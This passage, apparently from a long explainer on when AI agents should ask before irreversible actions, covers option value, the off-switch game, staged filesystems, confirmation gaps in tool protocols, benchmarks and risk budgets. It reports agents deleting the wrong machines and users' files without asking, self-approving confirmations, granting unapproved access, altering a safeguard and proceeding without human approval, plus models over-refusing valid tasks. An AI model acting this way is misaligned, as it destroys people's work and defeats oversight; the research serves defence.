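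The same problem can make it pointless to ask the colleague about the folder. If the user will decide tomorrow and will delete it whatever the colleague says, waiting costs $5 and has no benefit. Before an agent postpones a deletion for someone's sake, it needs to know that the person's answer can change the decision.

Some conflicts shrink when people describe the choice in more detail. In London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange seem to be in pure conflict over dividing it until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected value. The gain arises much like quasi-option value, because someone who splits an option into two versions can pick the better one.

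The colleague might need only one small spreadsheet from the folder. The agent could then delete everything else and give the user nearly all the space. Taking a day to find this out would still make the user wait for that space.

### Whose instructions and whose losses count

Developers of language models have mostly written rules about whose instructions prevail. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with several users as maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities within hard limits, such as not satisfying a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one. They tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to prioritize consistently when users' objectives conflicted.

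These tests fix the priorities in advance, so they measure whether a model follows a ranking, not how it would weigh a manager's $24 against a junior colleague's $80. Under a strict ranking, the model follows the manager's instruction however large the colleague's loss is, which amounts to giving that loss a weight of zero.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sets out such a ranking. The document's fundamental rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, and users' instructions. Text that the model reads through a tool has no authority of its own. If the colleague left a note in the folder asking people to keep it, the agent would not have to obey the note, but the note would still be good evidence of what she might lose.

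A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority. This suits a single user who changes her mind. But Yang et al. note that the interfaces they tested have only one user role, so messages from several people all arrive under that role. If the colleague wrote "keep the folder" and the user then wrote "delete it", applying the rule literally would favor whoever wrote last.

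OpenAI treats losses separately from instructions. One of its stated aims is to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and it asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent that fills in the details of a task itself should carefully control its side effects. These rules support asking about the folder, but the ranking of instructions does not settle how to weigh the colleague's loss against the user's convenience.

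Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes more explicitly between "principals", whose instructions the model acts on, and people whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users; the colleague would belong to the second group. In weighing a harm, the model should consider how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether they consented. The user can therefore agree to the loss of her own files but not of her colleague's. The constitution also allows a business to give different users authority over different matters, and says that the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

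Neither company gives a numerical weight for other people's losses. The decision about the folder does not require a precise one, since the agent waits at any weight above 0.3. A closer case would depend on a judgment that both documents leave to the model.

A single weight would not suit every outsider either. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that represent one party while talking to another, such as a vendor in a negotiation. Its benchmark of 75 conversations tests whether the agent stays loyal when the other side probes for information or presses for concessions. A vendor who has to accept a lower price loses money too, but an agent that gave that loss the same weight as its client's gain would have no reason to bargain.

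## Asking first or keeping a copy

An agent that doesn't know whether a deletion will hurt someone can ask first to find out, or it can keep a copy so the deletion can be undone. Each option has a drawback, and the folder case shows when each is worthwhile.

### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the colleague can answer reliably and at once, instead of tomorrow. If she says the folder is junk, which has an 80% chance, the agent deletes it today and gains the full $100. Otherwise the agent keeps the folder. Asking first is worth 0.8 × $100, or $80, compared with $20 for deleting without asking, so her answer is worth up to $60.

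People also forget what is in their folders. Suppose her answer is right 90% of the time, whether or not she needs the contents. The agent deletes when she says "junk", which can happen in two ways:

- The folder is junk and she says so. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the deletion gains $100.
- She needs the folder but has forgotten. The chance is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and the deletion loses $300 on balance ($400 minus $100).

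Asking her and following her answer is worth 0.72 × $100 − 0.02 × $300, or $66. Deleting without asking is worth $20, so her answer is worth up to $46. If she were right less than about 57% of the time, the agent would do better to ignore her and delete.

| Plan | Expected value, before the cost of the question |
|---|---|
| Delete today without asking | $20 |
| Ask now, answer right 90% of the time | $66 |
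| Wait a day for a free and reliable answer | $76 |
| Ask now, reliable answer | $80 |

Asking now is better than waiting a day only if the question costs less than $4. Interrupting somebody at work probably costs more than that, so the agent should usually leave her a message and come back tomorrow.

Her fallible answer is worth nothing if a reliable one will arrive tomorrow, because the agent would wait whatever she said. Even after she says "junk", there is a 2.7% chance that she needs the folder, and waiting is better whenever that chance is above 1.6%.

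The value of asking also depends on whom the agent asks. The user wants the space and knows nothing about the folder, so she would approve the deletion in every case, and asking her would give the agent no information. Yet confirmation prompts in today's agent software usually go to the user.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers reached the same calculation from the question of whether a machine would let people turn it off. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be what the action is worth to that person. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth zero. If the person always chooses well, deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she stops the action whenever U is negative. The robot's incentive to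 defer is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can never be negative, for the same reason that quasi-option value can't. For the folder, counting the user and the colleague together, U is $100 with probability 0.8 and −$300 with probability 0.2, so Δ is $80 − $20 = $60, as before.

An agent has an incentive to defer to a person only if the agent is unsure and the person chooses reasonably well. If the agent were certain that the folder was junk, a perfect answer would add nothing, and an answer that was right 90% of the time would reduce the expected gain from $100 to $90. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure of what people want, and knows that they make mistakes, has less reason to let them switch it off, but one that is too unsure will defer so often that it is of little use.

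Overconfidence is the more dangerous error for an agent that deletes things. If the agent put the chance that the colleague needs the folder at 1% instead of 20%, it would value her answer at only $3, so it would not pay $4 to ask her.

The basic game also has only one person, who holds the switch and lives with the result. On the server, the user holds the switch and the colleague bears the loss, so deferring to the user protects the colleague only if the user knows about her and cares about her loss.

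### One person, many questions

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, model a person who runs several agents at once and may have several questions waiting. Each agent has one task. It can do some of the work straight away, but it needs one missing fact to finish, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period the agent can work or search old records for the fact, and it can do either while a question is pending. The person is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

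The model has four penalties: w for each period a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for sending a question, and η for the time the person takes to answer it. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. The chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is q(k).

Their first theorem covers an agent with no other work left. It should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. If the person is unavailable, it should keep searching while it waits, as long as

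q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success saves, which is the person's time plus an average wait of 1/a periods. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks at once if sending a question costs 1.5 or less. If it costs 8, the agent asks only after three failed searches.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can also lower the total cost while increasing the number of questions people answer. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent by how seldom it asks.

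When several agents have questions for one person, no ranking that scores each question separately is always right. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only she can resolve, she should answer B first while A's agent searches, because A will probably not need her and she can then turn to the third.

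Wang and colleagues' practical rule adds a price for each pair of tasks, which is the extra cost of having them share one person instead of each having its own. If nobody can find anything by searching and no other work remains, that price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by a, and the person should answer the most urgent question first. Each further day of waiting on the folder question loses about $4 (0.8 × $5), so the person should answer it after a question from an agent whose task loses $30 a day.

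The rule is optimal when at most two facts are missing, and costs at most twice the optimum when searching can no longer help. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average, and 18% to 31% less than three simple rules such as always asking. Language-model agents then used it for purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring the queue if the person was rarely available, and nothing if she was always available. The 11.2% average comes from ten sets of tasks, and results varied widely among them.

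In this model, every answer is correct and no agent acts on a guess, so no agent deletes the wrong folder. The model describes how to schedule questions that somebody must resolve, but whether a question is worth asking still depends on the loss it might prevent.

### Buying the way back

When a choice can be reversed, it is worth paying less to investigate beforehand. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) models a buyer choosing between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. She pays for information while she considers, and can later return the new product for a fee. Being able to return it makes her investigate less before choosing. If the fee is low, she also chooses sooner, while a high fee makes her more inclined to pick the familiar product.

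If the colleague could have the folder rebuilt for $50, deleting it would gain $50 on balance even if she needed it. Her answer would then be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision.

Zhai and colleagues explain the stakes through a user who changes her instructions partway through a task. For each of their four classes of action, they describe what it takes to undo a step that conflicts with the new instructions. The examples here come from the server.

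| Class | Example | Unavoidable cost once the agent has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing) | Reading the folder | None |
| Reversible | Renaming the folder | Running the exact inverse, usually cheap |
| Compensable | Deleting a folder that someone can partly rebuild | A compensation cost above zero |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy | No payment is enough, and the agent can't fully meet the new instructions |

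These losses follow directly from the definitions, and a better planner can't reduce them after the act. The agent can avoid them only by delaying the act or by using tools that make it easier to reverse. Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for limiting the rest of the damage, in which the agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions and keeps everything before it. In tests with simulated tools, this rule matched the quality of starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

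Copying the folder before deleting it moves the deletion from the last class to the second. Let p be the chance that someone needs the folder, L her loss without it, s the cost of storing the copy and ρ the cost of restoring it. The copy is worth making, compared with deleting and keeping nothing, if

s < p × (L − ρ)

The right side is the put option from the investment models, worth $70 for the folder when restoring it costs $50.

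That comparison overstates the value of keeping a copy when the agent can also wait and ask. Deleting today with a copy is worth $100 − s − 0.2ρ, while asking first is worth $76, so the copy is better only if s + 0.2ρ is below $24. If restoring costs $50, storage must cost less than $14. Most folders cost far less than that to store for a few weeks, so keeping a copy is usually better.

The same comparison can be used to decide how long to keep the copy. If storage costs 10 cents a day and restoring the folder would save somebody $350, another day of storage is worth the cost if the chance that someone asks for the folder that day is above 1 in 3,500.

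Where the copy goes also matters. A trash folder on the same disk lets the user restore the data but frees no space, so she does not get her $100 until somebody empties it. A snapshot, which records a whole disk at one moment, has the same problem if it is stored on that disk. The agent needs cheaper storage elsewhere, and the colleague must be able to find the copy and have permission to open it. If the user wants the data gone because it is confidential, keeping a copy anywhere defeats the purpose of deleting it.

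### A filesystem that holds changes back

A staged commit delays the irreversible step itself. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, but its changes take effect only when somebody accepts them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS on this principle, after studying 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files. (The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval.)

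YoloFS stages all changes until the user commits or rejects them together, and the agent can't commit its own changes. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because restoring a snapshot can't undo the agent reading a password.

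To test the snapshots, Zhong and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. One command, for example, was a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, such as when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it, but the user could still recover the originals from disk. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

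YoloFS added little overhead. It read and wrote large files at within 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main overhead was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. YoloFS copies an existing file only when the agent opens it for writing. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS just hides the original, which takes up almost no extra storage but frees none before the commit.

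Staging also keeps other people from acting on a change before anyone can undo it, because they don't see the change until the commit. But staging protects only files, not emails or payments, and the protection ends at the commit. The user decides whether to commit, and may know no more about the colleague's folder than the agent does.

### How often anyone confirms

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. A program called a server provides the tools, and the host, which is the application the user works in, passes the agent's calls to the server. Either the server or the host can ask the user to confirm a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examines the source code of both servers and hosts.

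Based on a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official registry of MCP servers, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). Destructive tools include those that irreversibly delete data, send messages or move money. Another 8.9% have a check that the language model can pass by itself, for example by setting "confirm" to true. In one test, a model set that value on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked and without consulting the user. Only about 0.5% require a person's approval to run.

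The host may ask the user before a tool deletes something, so the 90% does not mean that nine in ten deletions go ahead unseen. But of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 have no approval step by default. Yao and colleagues paired the sampled tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs enforce no human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowers the figure to 47.5%. These percentages count combinations of software, not actual use. Language models did most of the classification. In a check of 60 tools, two people agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58, though the models sometimes called a reversible action destructive.

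Changing the hosts would make the most difference. If every host asked the user first unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would get many more needless prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

An agent can also stop without any prompt from the software. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 17 language models stop when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact or a conflict between two records, and the agent should refuse or ask because of it. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

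Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, effectively tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required a report. Some canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

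In one large group of tasks, the problem came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures in this group, a tool had shown the agent the warning before the failure, so more information would not have prevented most of them. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points mean little. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier.

Liu and colleagues also tried telling models to check every request and to stop if anything was wrong. This raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which had acted too readily, from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. It correctly held back 13.9 points more often, but its success on tasks it should have carried out dropped by 19.7 points.

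Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what stopping costs. Suppose one task in five should not go ahead. Per 100 tasks, the instruction would prevent about 3 wrong actions and stop about 16 good ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did nearly six times as much harm as a needless stop. This estimate is rough because some of the failures in the benchmark did no damage. Wrongly deleting the folder loses $300 on balance. A needless stop costs $5 if the agent asks and deletes the folder the next day, which makes the instruction clearly worthwhile. If the agent gives up instead, the stop costs the whole $100 and the instruction does more harm than good.

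### Prompts that nobody reads

A common objection to asking first is that people click "yes" without looking. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected support this. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Yao and colleagues recorded whether a prompt exists, not whether anyone reads it.

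The objection lowers the value of asking but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the colleague reads a fraction f of her prompts and answers those correctly, but approves the rest unread. Asking her at once is then worth $80 × f + $20 × (1 − f), which is $60 × f more than deleting without asking. If she reads one prompt in ten, asking adds $6.

Asking can also do harm if she approves without reading the prompt and the agent would otherwise have kept the folder. At a 30% chance that she needs the folder, deleting it without further information has an expected value of −$20, so the agent keeps it by default. Asking has an expected value of $70 if she answers correctly, but if she says "yes" without reading, the agent deletes the folder at an expected loss of $20. If she reads fewer than about 22% of her prompts, the agent does better to keep the folder and never ask.

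Every needless prompt may also make people less likely to read the next one. Suppose the colleague would read every prompt if she received ten a day, but only one in ten if she received a hundred. If the original ten were all as important as the folder, adding 90 harmless ones would cut the value of each original prompt from $60 to $6, a loss of $540 a day. The scheduling model of Wang and colleagues doesn't include this effect, because its extra questions delay answers but never make them worse. Asking about every tool that isn't labeled safe could therefore close, in theory, the gap that Yao and colleagues found, but much of it could remain in practice because people would skip many of the prompts.

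Copies and staging help because the agent no longer has to ask the user before taking recoverable actions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS prompts are also easier to judge because they ask about the file an agent is trying to open rather than the command it is trying to run. But a script approved every prompt in these tests, so the results show that people would face fewer prompts but don't show whether they would read them more carefully. A user can also approve the final list of staged changes without reading it.

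Designers must also decide what happens when nobody answers. YoloFS treats silence as a refusal, so a request to open a sensitive file is denied when it expires, and staged changes stay uncommitted. If the agent handled the folder this way, ignoring the prompt would cost the user $5 for each day of delay, but the colleague would still have her files.

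## What deployed agents destroy and systems that charge them for it

In 2026 an AI agent destroyed PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, cite this among several incidents in which coding agents deleted databases or wiped a user's home directory with a single command.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of three models, describes another loss in more detail. A user inside the company authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on shared hardware. The agent, running the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find machines with those names. It picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped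 after the user objected. Anything stored elsewhere could be copied back, so the permanent loss was limited to work that existed only on those machines. OpenAI does not say whose work it was.

Customers reported similar losses in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which Sol cleared a database by running destructive tests on it. In another, Sol deleted almost all the files on the investor Matt Shumer's Mac, after he had given it full access to the computer. It used a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the trash. Both accounts rest on users' own screenshots.

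### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI trains its coding models not to undo edits that a user makes while they are working. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. During training, a simulated user therefore kept making conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it did not undo them. On a test of the same ability, four successive Codex models scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76 out of 1. OpenAI did not test the newest model without this training, so the scores do not show how much the training helped. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, plus instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on.

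For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions and trained the models to avoid overwriting data without them.

| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided overwriting data and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

An agent that never edited anything would score 1 in the first column, just as a strong enough side-effect penalty makes an agent stop moving. The second column is a better measure of a useful agent, and Sol only matches the older model in that column.

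OpenAI also replayed real coding tasks from inside the company and had a monitoring model grade the agents' actions. Sol took severe unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate was low. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent. It also says that coding agents tend to assume an action is allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. An agent that assumes this might delete an unlabeled folder because nobody told it not to.

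OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with a model released in September 2026. The agents worked in realistic office applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Each task had a safe solution. For half the results in the table, the agent also had a policy telling it when to stop and ask the user for approval. Customers get this policy by default.

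| Unintended outcome | Sol | Sol, with policy | Astra | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All types combined | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rate of destructive actions fell to zero, but the rate of other actions that are hard to undo did not. A payment may settle before anyone notices it, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file to an outsider. The tasks were meant to be difficult, so the rates probably overstate how often agents take such actions in ordinary use.

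In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600 tasks, so a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six a day. The severe category includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data as well as deleting cloud data without approval, so these figures are not deletion rates. None of the four examples OpenAI published for Astra involves lost data. In three, the agent gave itself or another agent access that the user had not approved. In the fourth, it altered a safeguard that blocked a deployment the user had asked for.

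Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made it more careful. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

Requiring an agent to ask first works only if the agent waits for the user to answer. OpenAI reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

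### Harmless requests to tidy up

OpenAI warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run dangerous commands. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such instructions. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

They began with 66 ordinary tasks and used language models to propose 361 pairs, each with a plausible harm and a slightly reworded instruction that might cause it. An agent then tried the instruction. If nothing went wrong, another model revised the wording and the agent tried again, up to ten times. Every version had to be something a well-meaning user might write.

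The search found a harmful result for up to 72.5% of the pairs involving basic operating-system tasks when the agent was Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. These tasks had caused no harm in five runs with their original wording. Among the instructions that led to harm, one recurring pattern was a vague request to clean up that led the agent to delete too much. The researchers concluded that the agents do not reliably preserve data or limit their changes when the user doesn't state such limits.

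The 72.5% covers every kind of harm, including weakened security settings, and the search kept going until it found wording that led to harm, so the figure is not the chance that a request to tidy up will destroy something. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the harms they checked. Still, the pattern seems to extend beyond one model. The researchers gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each, and each agent did something harmful at least once on 35% to 54% of the instructions. All of these agents are older than GPT-5.6.

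### Whose loss the tests count

None of these tests varies who bears the loss, so a model could do well on all of them and still be careless with a colleague's folder. OpenAI's overwriting tests check whether a model preserves the user's own changes. OpenAI sorts its workplace results by type of outcome and defines a severe action as one that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Jones and colleagues rated possible harms by how serious they would be for the user or the operating system.

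A developer could test this by repeatedly giving an agent the same folder and instruction, changing the owner but not the chance that somebody needs the folder or what they would lose. The developer could then vary the loss to measure how much weight the agent gives each owner. In the folder case, waiting costs the user $24, so an agent that weighs everyone equally should start asking once the colleague's expected loss exceeds $24. If it starts only at $48, it is counting her loss at half weight.

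### A budget for irreversible harm

Tests like these judge one agent at a time, but many small losses can add up even if every agent follows its rules. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose to treat the harm that a group of agents may do as a limited resource, much as an operating system treats memory. The system works as follows:

1. The operator sets a charge for each type of action, equal to its residual loss at a chosen quantile. At the 95% level, the charge is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed at least 95% of the time, after any refund or recovery.
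2. A trusted program outside the agent identifies the type of action and looks up the charge, so the agent cannot set its own price. If the program does not recognize the action, it uses the most expensive type that might fit.
3. The program keeps a running account for each principal. Here that word means an agent, the workflow the agent belongs to, or the tenant, which is the customer that owns them both. Each account has a limit for a set period, such as a day.
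4. Before the agent acts, the program adds the new charge to what is already in all three accounts. If any total would exceed its limit, the program refuses the action or refers it to a person. Otherwise it reserves the charge.
5. The program confirms the charge once the action goes through, and refunds it if the agent cancels the action or successfully repairs the damage.

The deletion has a 20% chance of costing the colleague $400, so the charge at the 95% level is $400, five times her expected loss. With a daily limit of $1,000, the agent could delete two such folders before the program blocked a third. If the chance were 4%, the loss would be zero more than 95% of the time, so the charge would also be zero. The agent could then delete any number of such folders without using up its budget, even though asking first would still be worth $7.20 more per folder than deleting it today.

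Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The simulated company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. On average, it could recover 75% of an order's cost, but the charge was 52% of the price to allow for worse cases. Partway through each run, a supplier's price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

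When the system checked only individual orders, every purchase was within the rules, but losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the budget, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged about 0.48 times it. That average follows from the charges, since a $250,000 budget covers about $481,000 of orders at 52%, and the company loses an average of 25% of that, or $120,000.

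As the number of agents rose to 1,000, average losses under individual checks reached 48 times the limit, while losses under the budget stayed the same. Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well than the budget. If the system took as long to notice the losses as the rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone through.

The budget also blocked useful work. It allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the rush and then held up ordinary orders until the next period. Letting a person approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the activity after the rush and added $75,000 of recorded risk.

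These results depend on accurate charges. When the researchers halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. The budget then paid for about $962,000 of orders, which lost $240,000 on average, so slightly worse luck than usual was enough to push losses past $250,000. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. Charges that are too low are harder to notice than charges that are too high, because they look fine until the losses occur.

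Correct charges for individual orders can still fail when many orders go wrong together. When the rush cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses passed the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still showed those runs as safe. Such clustering is plausible because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found, in public records of agents' behavior, that the choice of outside action depended mainly on the task and not on the individual agent. Adding up the charges limits what an agent could gain by dividing an action into smaller ones, but the budget still assumes that nobody has mislabeled an action to lower its charge.

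Unlike a price, a limit on total harm doesn't require an action's benefit to exceed its charge. While enough budget remains, the basic rule lets an agent delete a folder with a $400 charge for a benefit of $1. Later the same day, with too little budget left, the agent might refuse a deletion with the same charge and a benefit of $10,000. The design lets the program give low-value work less priority as the budget runs down, but then someone has to estimate what each action is worth.

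### Charging against a safe default

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, also charges for each action, but compares it with a safer alternative that the insurance contract names in advance. For sending an email, the alternative is saving a draft. For deleting a database table, it is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. Because the contract fixes the alternative, nobody can choose a more favorable comparison afterwards. The charge, which Chen calls a toll, is

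toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

Here ρ is a risk measure, a formula that turns an uncertain loss into one number. Chen's main example is (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)], where L is the loss and a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. For the folder, with γ at 0.005 per dollar and no loss under the safe default, the toll is about $165. The toll approaches the expected loss of $80 as γ approaches zero, and rises toward the maximum loss of $400 as γ grows.

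Comparing an action with inaction matters when inaction is dangerous. Revoking the leaked database key immediately had an expected cost of $150, while leaving it until morning had an expected cost of $500. If ρ is the average, the toll for revoking the key is −$350, and Chen treats a negative toll as zero. The irreversibility budget would charge $300 for the same action because it has a 50% chance of destroying $300 of work. If the account were nearly full, the program would not revoke the key, and customer records would stay exposed.

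Chen's "irreversible authority premium" applies when the insurer is unsure which model of the world is right. It is the highest toll under any model the insurer considers possible. If the chance that the colleague needs the folder might be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the premium uses 20%. Chen proves that the premium is above zero if at least one of those models meets three conditions:

- The action never causes a smaller loss than the safe default, and sometimes causes a larger one.
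- Nothing the agent does later can fully make up the difference.
- The risk measure gives the action a strictly higher number because of that difference.

The third condition already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem gives little guidance on how large the premium should be. A second, more informative part of the result is that a new irreversible power increases the capital the insurer needs only if the power's worst-case risk exceeds that of everything the agent could already do. If the agent can already delete a $10,000 archive, permission to delete the folder may require no extra capital, though each use still carries a toll.

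Chen also proves a guarantee for a budget of tolls. The system estimates an upper limit for each toll, subtracts it from the budget and refuses any action that the remaining budget can't cover. If all the upper limits hold together with 95% probability, the true tolls stay within the budget in total with at least that probability. Upper limits that still hold once the agent adapts its behavior to them are difficult to find, because common statistical methods assume that it won't adapt. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent will behave better overall since, as Chen notes, an agent may simply refuse to act if it has no safer way to do the job.

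### Insuring actions from an agent's record

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance from traces, which record the tools an agent used and the order it used them in. The same model can be harmless in a test project but cause very large losses in a bank, so they price each combination of customer, task and trace.

Their formula gives each action a score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when in the task it happens and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. They then multiply the total by the action's irreversibility. Reading a file therefore scores zero however sensitive the system is. The score for the whole trace helps determine the chance and size of a claim, and the premium is

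premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

where θ covers the insurer's margin and λ sets how much it charges for rare large losses. For the folder, with θ at zero, λ at 0.3 and a policy that pays the whole loss, the premium is $80 + 0.3 × $400, or $200. If the policy had a $500 deductible, there would be no claim and no premium, although the colleague could still lose $400.

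In 25,000 simulated episodes, charging every customer the same price missed the expected claim by an average of $17,700. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. But the claims came from the same written rules that turned traces into prices, so this mainly shows how much the amounts those rules produce vary between customers. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. This supports the classification, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. No large record of real claims against agents exists yet.

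Better prices didn't reduce losses, because insurance only changes who pays. Losses fell when the system also used the trace to decide when to review or stop an action. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of episodes, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection. The losses in this test still came from assumed dollar values.

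The approach requires a defined role, with fixed types of task and limited permissions, so that the insurer can compare episodes. Xu and colleagues consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable by this method. Even with defined roles, one faulty model update could cause claims from many customers at once, and selling more policies would not spread that risk. The purchasing agents' simultaneous orders create the same problem. To handle it, the insurer must limit coverage or bring in outside capital.

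### What these prices leave out

All three prices measure possible damage. An option value also depends on whether anyone will learn something useful before the decision and on how much is lost by waiting. In the table, one fact about the folder changes at a time. The settings are those above, and the safe default is assumed to cause no loss.

| Folder case | Budget charge | Toll | Insurance premium | Advantage of waiting a day over deleting now |
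|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | $400 | $165 | $200 | $56 |
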